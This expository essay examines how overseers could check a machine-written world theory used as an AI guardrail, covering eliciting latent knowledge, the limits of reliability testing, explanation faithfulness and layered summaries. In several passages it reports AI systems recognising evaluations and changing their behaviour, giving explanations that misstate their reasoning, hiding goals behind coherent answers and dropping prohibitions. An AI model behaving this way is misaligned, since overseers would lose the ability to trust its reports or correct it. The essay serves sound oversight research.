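Overseers also see fewer outcomes for the guardrail than for ordinary predictions, because nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have caused harm. They would learn about some of the dangerous actions it wrongly approved, but almost none of the safe ones it wrongly blocked. Before an action goes ahead, they can only look for warning signs, for example by asking the question in several ways and treating disagreement as a reason to wait. Potash's results suggest that this would catch some bad answers, but not a false belief that the system applies consistently.

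### What people would say and what is true

When overseers ask a system whether X is true, it may instead return the probability that a person would say so. The two answers agree wherever people are right, so overseers can't tell them apart with questions whose answers everyone already knows. They differ where people are mistaken, which is also where an AI's knowledge would be most useful.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described this problem in 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge". In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Its developers train it to answer "is the diamond still there?" using cases where people know the answer. The system could learn to report what its internal calculations represent, or it could learn to predict what a person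 watching the camera would say. Both would score perfectly in training. If a thief then takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system's calculations may well represent the theft, but a system that had learned to predict the person's answer would still answer "yes".

Scientist AI tries to avoid the problem by separating "someone wrote X" from "X is true". For most texts, its data record only that someone wrote them. For example, the data might include the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, recorded as something the society said. Bengio and colleagues expect the claim itself to get a very low probability because it conflicts with so much other evidence. Only direct measurements, the results of computations, and proven statements would go into the data as true.

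In training, whenever the data record that somebody wrote X, the Explainer has to propose "X is true" as one possible cause. The Predictor is thus trained to judge truth even in fields where nearly all the data are people's statements. Overseers would then ask whether X is true, since asking whether somebody would write X would tell them only what people say.

This relies on the system learning that the factual form refers to the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, because one fact can explain many statements at once. If a thousand people report an eclipse, the simplest explanation is that there was one. But they treat this as a premise that still needs experimental support. The argument also looks weaker for widespread mistakes. "Textbooks taught X" can explain a thousand statements of X about as briefly as "X is true" does, so only other evidence, such as measurements, can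 decide between them.

They also acknowledge that the design doesn't fully solve the problem. The network might contain knowledge that it can't express in words, and this would never appear in an explanation. Consistency checks help little, because answers that only reflect a well-informed person's opinions would be fairly consistent too.

A better test would use questions on which people were once wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, but researchers then found that a bacterium causes many of them. Overseers could train a system only on records from before that discovery and ask it in both forms what causes ulcers. If it gave the bacterium a higher probability than doctors of the time did, that would be good evidence that it wasn't just imitating them. If it answered that stress was the cause, the result would be ambiguous, because the old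 records may not contain enough evidence to identify the bacterium.

### How many answers rule out a rare failure

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in a million is badly wrong, overseers would need, by the rule of three, about 3 million verified answers with no failures. Asking the questions is easy, but verifying the answers would take 300 reviewer-years at ten minutes each, the pace of the reviewers who checked 10,000 mechanisms a year. Even then, a guardrail that checked ten million actions a day could make up to ten bad mistakes daily.

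Engineers ran into this limit long ago. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) discusses a requirement that critical systems in airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

To see what testing could show, they assumed that failures occur at random at a constant rate, and that the tester starts with no opinion about what the rate is. If the software has then run for T hours without failing, the probability that it will run for at least another t hours is

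T / (T + t)

When t equals T, this is one half. So to have even odds that the software will run for a billion hours without failing, one must test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A shorter test is enough only if the tester already has strong reasons to trust the software. In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods would require an exorbitant amount of testing.

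Fixing each failure as it appears also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose developers kept testing and fixing it. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that cause failures rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Overseers who correct a theory whenever it gives a wrong answer will probably see the same pattern.

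Asking several separately built systems the same question has the same weakness as using several reviewers, since the systems also tend to make the same mistakes. When engineers had separate teams write programs for one task, the combined programs were more reliable than single ones, but much less reliable than they would have been if the programs had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

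Computers have since become fast enough to run far more tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and concluded that its basic message still held, but that other doubts now mattered more. One is whether testers can trust the "test oracle", whatever decides if an output is correct. This is an even bigger problem for a theory of the world than for an aircraft's software, because nobody has a reliable source of correct answers to many of the questions that matter.

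### One exception among a billion situations

Asking questions also has a logical limit, even if every answer is correct. The computer scientist Dana Angluin worked it out in the 1980s in her research on learning by queries. Suppose n yes-or-no facts describe each situation, giving 2^n possible situations, and an action is harmful in exactly one of them. The questioner doesn't know which one, so the system might be following any of 2^n rules. Each answer of "harmless" about a situation eliminates only one rule, so in the worst case it takes 2^n − 1 questions to find the right one. That is about a million questions when n is 20 and a billion when n is 30.

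A written theory has an advantage here over a system that people can only question. A rule with 30 conditions fits in a few lines, and someone who reads those lines can see the exception without asking anything. Reading an entire theory with a million mechanisms is a huge task, but much smaller than asking a billion questions.

In principle, overseers could find the harmful situation faster by asking about whole groups of situations. They could ask whether it is among those in which the first fact is true, then keep halving the remaining situations. With 30 facts, this would take only 30 questions. But to answer the first one, the inference machine would have to find one exception among half a billion situations. If it instead estimated the average chance of harm across the group, the exception would change the result by about two parts in a billion, too little to notice in an approximate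 answer.

### Judging unseen answers by the ones people have checked

All testing by sample assumes that the unchecked answers resemble the checked ones. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC argues that nobody should assume this about a neural network, because training has shaped the network to look good to people and may have shaped it to fool them. For example, low error on 100 random inputs shouldn't lead anyone to conclude that the average error is low. The researcher is happy to learn about the natural world from samples, because nature has no such history.

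This criticism of random testing goes too far in one respect. If overseers draw their test questions at random from those the system will face in use, the usual statistics apply no matter how the network was produced. But those statistics limit only the average rate of failure. Christiano conceded this when readers questioned him about his proposal that relied on random checks, agreeing that developers would need some other way to deal with failures too rare to appear in training.

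One reader described a system that gives a catastrophic answer at random, just often enough to matter. Suppose the system fails on average once in 30 million answers, and overseers check 3 million answers before using it for another 30 million. It has a 90% chance of passing the test and a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in use.

The objection is stronger when test questions differ from real ones. Real queries about catastrophic actions should be rare, so overseers would have to invent many test questions, and a system might recognize these as tests. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some current AI systems can tell when people are evaluating them and change their behaviour. Scientist AI would keep no memory from one query to the next, so it couldn't count how many questions it had answered, but it could still recognize a test from the wording of a question.

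ARC wants to estimate how often a network will fail by analysing its internal workings. The researcher illustrates how this differs from sampling by asking what fraction of the whole numbers below 2^30 (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 540 of them do, sampling gives an estimate of 54% for the whole range. ARC's approach is to start from a reason to expect half, count the 1,000 known results exactly and still assume half for the rest, so the estimate stays extremely close to 50%. If the true fraction is something else, there should be a structural reason for it, and ARC aims to find that reason and build it into the estimate.

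For a neural network, the equivalent would be finding the structure that produces a rare catastrophic answer without having seen such an answer. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into the weights. The researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such structure.

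## Does an explanation of one answer reveal what the theory says?

A query gives overseers a probability but not the reasons for it. A local explanation should give those reasons, and it is short enough to read even when the theory isn't. How much it reveals about the theory depends on how the system produced the explanation.

A trace lists the steps that led to the answer. A fitted explanation is a simpler account that a person or the system itself constructs afterwards to match the answer. The two can look the same to a reader. For example, "The risk is low because the patient's liver clears the drug normally" could be a line from the calculation or a plausible remark that played no part in it.

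*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a system designed to produce traces. Given a pair of observations, it finds a short program that turns the first into the second, built from basic operations it has learned. Running the program produces a list of intermediate states, which is the derivation. The operations and states are the network's internal codes rather than words, so a trace can be faithful but unreadable.

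### The limits of fitted explanations

Two well-known methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), produce fitted explanations for any model that people can query. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how the answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the model's answer for one case and its average answer, and divides that difference among the features of the case, such as a patient's age and dose.

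Suppose dose is the model's only feature. The average predicted risk is 8%, and the model predicts 20% for a patient on 50 mg, so SHAP attributes the extra 12 percentage points to the dose. That attribution would be the same whether a slightly higher dose raised the predicted risk to 60% or lowered it to 5%, so it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to change the dose.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that the problem extends to every method whose shares add up to the full difference, as SHAP's do, and which treats each feature separately when the features don't interact. If the model could be any reasonably complex neural network, such a method can predict how the answer would change near the case in question no better than random guessing. This is a worst-case result, but they also found failures on eight standard datasets.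 The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME approximates the model only near the original input, and it becomes unreliable further away. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times with changed inputs.

### Whether written reasons match the answers

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Researchers test whether these explanations are faithful by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models disclosed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases.

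Other measurements are more favourable. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found faithfulness rates between 39.7% and 89.9%, which depended more on training method than on model size. Such figures also depend on the classifier that judges the reasoning, as *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) warns. One reason for low scores is that a model may choose its answer early and write the rest of its reasoning to justify it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) examines this pattern sentence by sentence.

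Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other AI models then saw the answer and guessed what the first model would say about a similar patient, once without its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

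score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information specific to how it reaches its answers.

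However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so someone who believed the explanation would have learned a rule that the model didn't follow.

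Even a helpful explanation may not report how an answer was derived. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared step-by-step reasoning with justifications that older models wrote after answering. Step-by-step reasoning raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy in predicting the models' answers to related questions by 30.2 percentage points, and a stronger judge's by 14.9 points. The later justifications raised accuracy by 31.5 and 15.6 points, although they can't have produced answers that were already written. A high score on this kind of test therefore shows that an explanation helps predict similar cases, but not that it reports the derivation.

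### How the Explainer works

The 2026 Scientist AI design tries to make explanations part of the calculation. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient will suffer serious muscle damage from simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. With invented numbers, the system could answer like this:

1. The Explainer, a trained generative model, proposes a statement that bears on the question, such as "this patient's liver clears the drug slowly".
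2. The Predictor gives the statement a 10% chance of being true.
3. The Predictor puts the risk of muscle damage at 2% if the statement is true and 0.1% if it is false.
4. The system averages these, weighting each by its probability: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%.

In practice the Explainer may propose several linked statements, and the combinations of true and false quickly become too many to add up, so the system samples them instead. The Predictor draws "true" or "false" for each statement according to its probability, then answers the question given those values. The system repeats this with other draws and other sets of statements, then averages the answers. It can show the user the statements along with the result.

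When an answer that depends on these statements fits the data badly, training adjusts both the answer and the probabilities the Predictor gave to the statements. Bengio and colleagues argue that the stated reasoning therefore has to contribute to accuracy, and that training will penalize a rationale that merely sounds plausible, because it will violate the rules of probability. For example, if the Predictor gave the probabilities above but answered 0.01% when asked directly, that answer would conflict with the one the probabilities imply.

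Penalizing inconsistency works against a rationale that contradicts the answer, but an irrelevant rationale can be consistent. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the patient's blood pressure is normal", and the Predictor gives a risk of 0.29% whether or not that is true. The average is still 0.29%, so there is no inconsistency to penalize, even though the statement sounds medically relevant and has no effect on the predicted risk. A reader can spot this only by seeing the probabilities next to the statements, so overseers should insist on both.

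Longer explanations won't necessarily fix inconsistency either. In Potash's test of models without this training, the two most consistent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer (a token is a word or part of one), while three less consistent models used 4,400 to 7,200. Where DeepSeek V4-Pro's answers conflicted, its largest errors were in the probabilities of the underlying statements rather than in what it inferred from them. In the simvastatin example, the mistake would be in the 10% rather than in the 2% or the 0.1%.

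### What the Explainer leaves out

The simvastatin explanation is a trace, since the calculation used the statement about the liver. But it doesn't include the mechanism that connects slow clearance to muscle damage. That connection appears only as two numbers, 2% and 0.1%, which come from a neural network that nobody can read. The Explainer could propose the general rule as a further statement, but it generates statements to help with the question at hand. The system could therefore answer millions of questions without writing out the whole theory.

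If the system answers without the Explainer, any explanation it attaches will be a fitted one, so overseers need to know which method produced the number the guardrail used.

Bengio and colleagues admit a deeper gap, which is that explanations leave out whatever the network has learned but can't put into words. They worry most about a hidden process in the network that pursues its own goal, gives mostly coherent explanations and distorts only the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such a process would have to either show up in the explanations or keep many answers wrong in a coordinated way, which they argue is very unlikely to arise from training.

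That reply is about hidden goals, but ordinary knowledge can be just as hard to put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say why. If the network had learned something similar, it could raise the 2% to 5% without adding anything to the explanation. The new answer might be more accurate, but a reader couldn't check the reason for the change.

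In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge), Bengio (2025) accepted that the system might contain knowledge that its answers leave out. He argued that, with enough data and computing power, people could still trust its high-confidence judgments about whether something was true or false. That may be enough for a guardrail, which can block an action whenever the system's confidence is low. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to learn what the theory contains, because an explanation could be true in every line and still omit the most important point.

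When Bengio was asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named the risk that the statements would change meaning during training. If "clears the drug slowly" came to mean something slightly different inside the network, the explanation would still read well. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen but can't completely rule it out, and he suggests testing whether the statements have the same meaning as they would in an ordinary language model.

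### Making people depend on the explanation

One could try to get honest explanations by rewarding a system for accurate predictions and penalizing explanations that sound suspicious. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes has pointed out that this doesn't force the explanation to match the reasoning behind the prediction. If they don't match, overseers can't use the explanation to anticipate how the system will behave in new situations.

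Barnes's alternative is to have people make the predictions using only what the system has written, and to score the text by how well they predict. This is part of a larger proposal called imitative generalization. Knowledge left out of the text can't help them, so the scoring gives the system an incentive to include it.

In one of Barnes's examples, every husky in a set of dog photos happens to be standing on snow. A network could learn to answer "husky" whenever the bottom half of the photo is white. It could also produce the explanation that huskies are large and fluffy and look like wolves. The answers and the explanation would seem excellent until someone showed it a husky on grass. If people had to label the photos from written instructions, the white-pixel rule could affect their labels only if it were in the instructions, where people would see that it was silly.

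Barnes's test is stricter than those by Mayne and colleagues and by Hong and Roth, whose observers saw the model's answer to the original question and only had to guess its answer to a similar one. To apply it to the Explainer, overseers could give doctors the statements without the final probability and see whether the doctors arrive at roughly the same risk. They could then replace a statement with its opposite and see whether the doctors' estimates change as the system's does. If doctors given only the statements can't get close to the system's answer, the explanation is missing something important.

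One drawback of the test is that some knowledge is hard to convey in writing. People recognize dogs partly through visual impressions they can't describe, so a system that has to teach people through text alone may be less accurate than one that simply answers. Developers would have to accept less accurate predictions or allow some that nobody can explain. Having people make predictions is also slow, so overseers could apply the test only to a sample of answers.

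### A system that teaches its user

A single explanation may fail because the reader lacks the background to follow it. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model act as a teacher. Over a long conversation, it would work out what the user knows and misunderstands, offer clarifications without being asked, and adapt its explanations. They imagine a chess program that finds out which ideas a player has mastered and sets puzzles to introduce a strategy that no human has used. Developers could then test whether the player can predict the program's evaluation of new positions.

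This could help with concepts that have no human equivalent, which are among the hardest things to check in a machine-written theory. An overseer who doesn't understand a term could keep asking about it until it made sense. The model could then write a report of the conversation for others to check.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviour, so they think methods that inspect a model's internals may suit high-stakes uses better, especially if the model might be deceptive. They also point out that models often can't correctly explain their own behaviour. They suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal workings, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery, and look for explanations that conflict with what the changes reveal. They argue that a false story is hard to keep up through a long conversation, which creates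 many chances for contradictions.

The Scientist AI's Predictor would be poorly suited to teaching. A teacher has to remember the pupil and tries to change what the pupil believes, but the Predictor has no memory between queries, and its training must not reward it for the effects of its answers. A separate program would have to do the teaching and consult the Predictor. Overseers would then have to trust that program's choice of what to explain, even though it could use its information about what they don't understand to predict which omissions they won't notice.

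### One correct explanation, two theories

Suppose the doctor now asks about a different patient, who takes simvastatin and no other medicine. The system puts the yearly risk of serious muscle damage at 0.1% and gives this explanation:

1. The patient takes 40 mg of simvastatin every evening.
2. An enzyme called CYP3A4 breaks down much of the drug.
3. The patient's liver is healthy, so the enzyme works normally.
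4. The level of the drug in the blood therefore stays in the usual range.
5. At that level, serious muscle damage is rare.

Even if every step is correct and was used in the calculation, the explanation omits the fact that clarithromycin, a common antibiotic, blocks CYP3A4. Taking it with simvastatin can greatly raise the amount of simvastatin in the blood, and doctors avoid the combination because it can destroy muscle tissue. The omission is appropriate because this patient doesn't take clarithromycin.

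But a theory without the mechanism for clarithromycin would produce the same five steps and the same 0.1%. Nobody could tell from this explanation which of the two theories the system had. The two theories would give identical explanations for every patient who doesn't take the antibiotic, so reading a thousand more of those wouldn't help.

If one patient in 500 takes both drugs, a random sample of 1,000 explanations has about a 14% chance of covering no such patient. Even if the sample includes one, the faulty theory may give the same five steps again. The reviewer then has to notice that a sixth is missing, and reviewers are particularly bad at spotting omissions.

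Explanations of randomly chosen answers are better than random fragments of the theory at showing the mechanisms people use most. A mechanism that affects one answer in ten will appear repeatedly, but 10,000 explanations have only about a 10% chance of including one that affects one answer in 100,000. Choosing answers at random is a sensible way to divide reviewers' time if errors do similar amounts of harm, but a poor one if errors on the rarest questions do the most.

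Covering every combination is much harder. Two thousand drugs make 1,999,000 pairs, and an explanation for a patient on five drugs can cover only ten of them. Reviewers would need to read at least 199,900 explanations to see each pair once, which would take 20 reviewer-years at ten minutes each. For combinations of three drugs, the minimum is about 13,300 reviewer-years.

Overseers can do better by querying the system directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise. They could keep the patient the same, add each of the other 1,999 drugs in turn, and see which ones change the risk. A pharmacist could then compare the results with a list of known interactions and would see that adding clarithromycin didn't change the risk. The comparison wouldn't reveal a missing interaction that nobody has discovered yet, because the list wouldn't include it either.

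## Can layered summaries stand in for the whole theory?

An explanation of one answer covers only the mechanisms that answer needed, whereas a summary of the theory's text starts from all of them, including those nobody has asked about. A language model can't condense a million mechanisms in one go, so it has to summarize them in layers.

### Building and reading the tree

To build a hierarchical summary, a model condenses the theory in batches and then condenses the results. With batches of 100, a million mechanisms become 10,000 first-level summaries, then 100 second-level summaries, then a single overview.

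A reader starts with the overview and reads the 100 second-level summaries behind it. They pick one that looks important, read the 100 first-level summaries behind that, pick another, and read its 100 mechanisms. Following one path from the overview to a single mechanism therefore means reading about 300 items. At 45 items a day, that takes about seven working days, compared with 100 years for the whole theory.

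Checking the tree takes much more work than reading it, because nobody can tell whether a summary is fair without reading the 100 items it condenses. The tree has 10,101 summaries, so checking them all means reading 1,010,100 items, slightly more than the theory itself. Nearly all of that reading is for the 10,000 first-level summaries. One reviewer could check the overview and all 100 second-level summaries in a year. Checking 300 random first-level summaries would take another three years. If all 300 were fair and the reviewer never missed a problem, the rule of three would imply with 95% confidence that at most 1% of first-level summaries, or 100 of the 10,000, are unfair.

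### Concepts that take pages to translate

A summary is useful only to people who know the words in it. A machine's theory may use concepts that have no human equivalent, and a single term might take many paragraphs of English to explain. The explanation gets longer still when such terms build on one another. If one term takes 1,000 simpler terms to explain, and each of those takes 1,000 short pieces of English, explaining the first term takes a million pieces. Each further layer multiplies the length by 1,000, so a full translation grows exponentially with the number of layers.

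Paul Christiano has proposed dealing with this through compound representations, short texts that refer to slightly simpler descriptions, which may refer to simpler ones still. For example, "avoid simvastatin with type-K drugs" might refer to "type K: drugs that block enzyme X", and so on down to pieces of English that a person can read in five seconds. Readers open only the references they need.

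AI systems would help people at each layer. A person first trains a system that works with plain English. Many copies of that system then help the person handle much larger descriptions and train a second system to compress them into a more efficient vocabulary. The second system then helps to train a third. Nobody reads the third vocabulary directly, but overseers can still test it. Christiano compares this to compressing a picture into a code that no human understands, where the overseer recovers a picture from the code and compares it with the original.

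A weakness of this test is that the system learns to discard whatever the overseer doesn't expect to need, so a rare exception could disappear without anyone noticing. Christiano himself wrote that it was completely unclear whether the proposal was realistic.

### OpenAI's book summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, ran an early test of layered summaries in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3 to summarize novels. A program split each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then condensed those summaries, usually in three more rounds, until one was left. People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing between pairs of its own. They read only the text that the model had to condense at that step, which took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a whole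 book.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than human-written summaries. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors built up. During training, people judged each summary only against its direct input, so a mistake in one summary was treated as fact in the summary above it. Wu and colleagues thought letting people consult the original text might have helped, but the models of the time couldn't take in enough text to make this practical.

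Splitting the book caused other mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that emerge from many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Summaries of a theory could likewise omit ten mechanisms that each raise a risk slightly, even if together they make an action dangerous.

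Another of their findings is more worrying for overseers. After they renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although that character now had a different name. If a theory claimed that asthma protects pneumonia patients, a model that knows medicine might similarly replace the claim with the textbook account. Reviewers would then approve a summary that was more accurate than the theory, and the system would go on using the false mechanism.

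### Accurate summaries that overstate their case

Current models are far better than GPT-3. For *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Two experts then rated the tools' reviews of this literature without knowing which tool had written which, and found them largely accurate but not very insightful.

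The tools were worse at judging how much support a claim had. When asked where the articles agreed, all three gave overconfident answers, and one reported "absolute consensus". Their instructions allowed them to call something a consensus only if the articles demonstrated it. The tools correctly identified all 18 articles that discussed the plume in depth, but they wrongly classified between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as in-depth too.

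Summaries can also broaden the claims they report. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that dropped a quantity, put a past result into the present tense or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B introduced at least one of these changes in 26% to 73% of cases. The rate for Claude models ranged from about zero to 20%. Asking for accuracy made the problem slightly worse. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same medical articles.

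These models are now old, and switching to the present tense is harmless in a theory whose laws already use it. But the most common change was dropping a quantity, which would matter. For example, "most antibiotics are safe with simvastatin" could become "antibiotics are safe with simvastatin".

One possible cause is that AI models rate sweeping scientific claims more highly than either experts or laypeople do, as *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports. Working from condensed text may also contribute. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) describes a test in which a model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The test covered only one model. If other models behave the same way, confidence could grow at each step in a tree of summaries, because every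 level above the first is written from condensed text.

In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) summarized books and court records of more than 100,000 tokens by carrying passages from the original up the tree alongside the summaries. The final summaries were more faithful than those from ordinary merging. A tree for a theory could carry up the text of important mechanisms in the same way, but only if the system first recognized them as important.

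### Why exceptions disappear

Suppose each level of the tree keeps a particular rare exception with probability 0.8. The chance that the exception reaches the overview is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. To raise that chance to 0.95, each level would have to keep the exception with probability 0.983.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured a similar decline. They planted 20 rules in a long simulated conversation, such as "never use Redis for caching", and had a model summarize it repeatedly. On average 91% of the rules survived the first round, 62% the second and 46% the third. They were promoting their own way of storing facts, but their test was also gentler than the tree, which shortens the text 100-fold at every level. Their three rounds together shortened it only 31-fold.

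Smaller batches might help. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models kept more of users' standing instructions when they had less text to summarize. But with batches of 10 instead of 100, summarizing a million mechanisms takes six levels instead of three. Each level would then have to keep an exception with probability 0.89 to match three levels at 0.8.

Exceptions are also more likely to disappear than other content. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines the summaries that AI coding agents write when a conversation gets too long for them. In 44 real sessions, 81% of users' instructions survived the next summary. The agents dropped only 6% of instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue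 the task, and that it can continue without a prohibition, though not correctly.

The same logic applies to a theory. If one patient in 500 takes both simvastatin and clarithromycin, leaving out that interaction worsens at most one answer in 500. For a summarizer that optimizes average accuracy, a sentence that improves one answer in 50 is worth ten times as much. Weighting answers by the harm a mistake would cause could make the interaction the better one to include, as long as the summarizer can identify which mistakes are harmful.

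If a theory has 1,000 dangerous exceptions and the overview has space for 20, even a perfect summarizer must omit at least 98% of them.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) make this limit precise in *Context Compaction Theory*. The model has to write its summary before it knows what people will ask. They compare it to a person who knows the theory but not the question, and who sends a single message to someone who knows only the question. The shortest summary that can answer a set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets the second person do the same.

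Known results about such messages then set a minimum length for summaries. Suppose each of the million mechanisms is equally likely to have an exception or not, with no pattern. A summary that lets people tell with 90% accuracy whether any given mechanism has an exception needs at least 530,000 bits. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so the summary would need about 90,000 words, the length of a novel.

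Rare exceptions take much less space. If only 1,000 mechanisms have exceptions, about 11,400 bits are enough to identify them, and a plain list of their numbers would fit on a few pages. This suggests keeping exceptions in a separate register instead of relying on summaries to preserve them. Wang and colleagues tested something similar. Summaries by a range of mostly small models kept only 17% of users' standing restrictions on average, but over 90% survived when a separate program extracted them into a list.

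A theory's register might list every mechanism that can turn a low predicted risk of harm into a high one. A reviewer could check 1,000 entries in about a month. Whatever builds the register still has to recognize each dangerous exception, but only once, while reading the mechanism itself.

### Knowing where to look

In principle, a reader can recover anything the overview omits by following the tree down to the original text. But an overview that says simvastatin is safe with most common medicines gives the reader no particular reason to look further. The clarithromycin mechanism is in one of 10,000 batches, so a reader who picks a branch at random at each level has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching it. A reader who already suspects a problem with antibiotics could query the system instead. AI debaters might help by arguing over which branch to open.

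Reading a whole level is more reliable. If each level keeps the exception with probability 0.8, someone who reads all 100 second-level summaries has a 64% chance of seeing it, compared with 51% for someone who reads only the overview. Reading all 10,000 first-level summaries raises the chance to 80%, but takes a year.

Wu and colleagues point out that a reader can trace an isolated fact in a summary back to the original text. This exposes claims that the model invented or distorted, but not facts it left out. To look for omissions, overseers can start with a mechanism that states an exception and read the three summaries above it. With only four items to read per exception, one reviewer could check 300 exceptions in about five weeks. The results would show how often exceptions appear at each level, and whether the summaries merely omit them or contradict them, as "antibiotics are safe with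 simvastatin" does.

### Summaries that provably leave nothing out

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a stronger kind of summary, called a sound abstraction. An abstraction describes the world in broader terms than the detailed model it is based on. It is sound if it includes, in those broader terms, everything that can happen in the detailed model. It may also allow things that the detailed model rules out.

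Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch contains 100 mechanisms, each describing how one drug affects the level of simvastatin in the blood. Clarithromycin multiplies the level by 10, and the other 99 drugs multiply it by between 1 and 1.2. An ordinary summary might be that these drugs raise the level by less than 20% on average, which is true but dangerous for a patient on clarithromycin. A sound summary would be that each drug multiplies the level by between 1 and 10. This allows for a drug that multiplies it by 5, although the batch contains none.

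A computer can prove that the summary is sound by checking that all 100 numbers fall within the range. At the next level, it checks that a broader range contains all 100 ranges below it. The exception can't be lost from one level to the next, so there is no factor of 0.8 to multiply at each level.

Sound summaries also help readers decide where to look. If anything above five times the usual level is dangerous, the upper limit of 10 shows that this batch may contain a dangerous drug, and a program can find the mechanism that set the limit. If another batch has a range of 1 to 1.2, nobody needs to open it to approve any one of its drugs. Even five drugs from that batch taken together would raise the level to at most 1.2^5, or about 2.5, times the usual level if their effects multiply.

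Making the summary sound also makes it vaguer. For a patient who takes five drugs from the batch that includes clarithromycin, the sound summary allows the level to rise by a factor of 10^5, or 100,000. The true maximum is 10 × 1.2^4, or about 21, but the summary omits that only one of the drugs has a large effect. A guardrail that relied on it would block even harmless combinations. Overseers could fix this by listing clarithromycin separately from the other 99 drugs, but each such split makes the summary longer. With too few splits, the ranges near the top of the tree may become so wide that the overview rules out almost nothing.

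Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest using a vaguer one that lists things people might do, and checking that a plan is safe for all of them. For example, a hospital's model might include only the possibilities that a patient takes a dose, skips it or doubles it. This is easy to read, but it rules out any treatment that would be dangerous at double the dose, even for careful patients.

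A proof also requires a formal theory. "Clarithromycin can greatly raise the level of simvastatin" has no exact range until someone translates it into mathematics or code, and someone must then check the translation. The computation required can also be enormous. Dalrymple and colleagues say this about world models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics, which are near the top of their scale.

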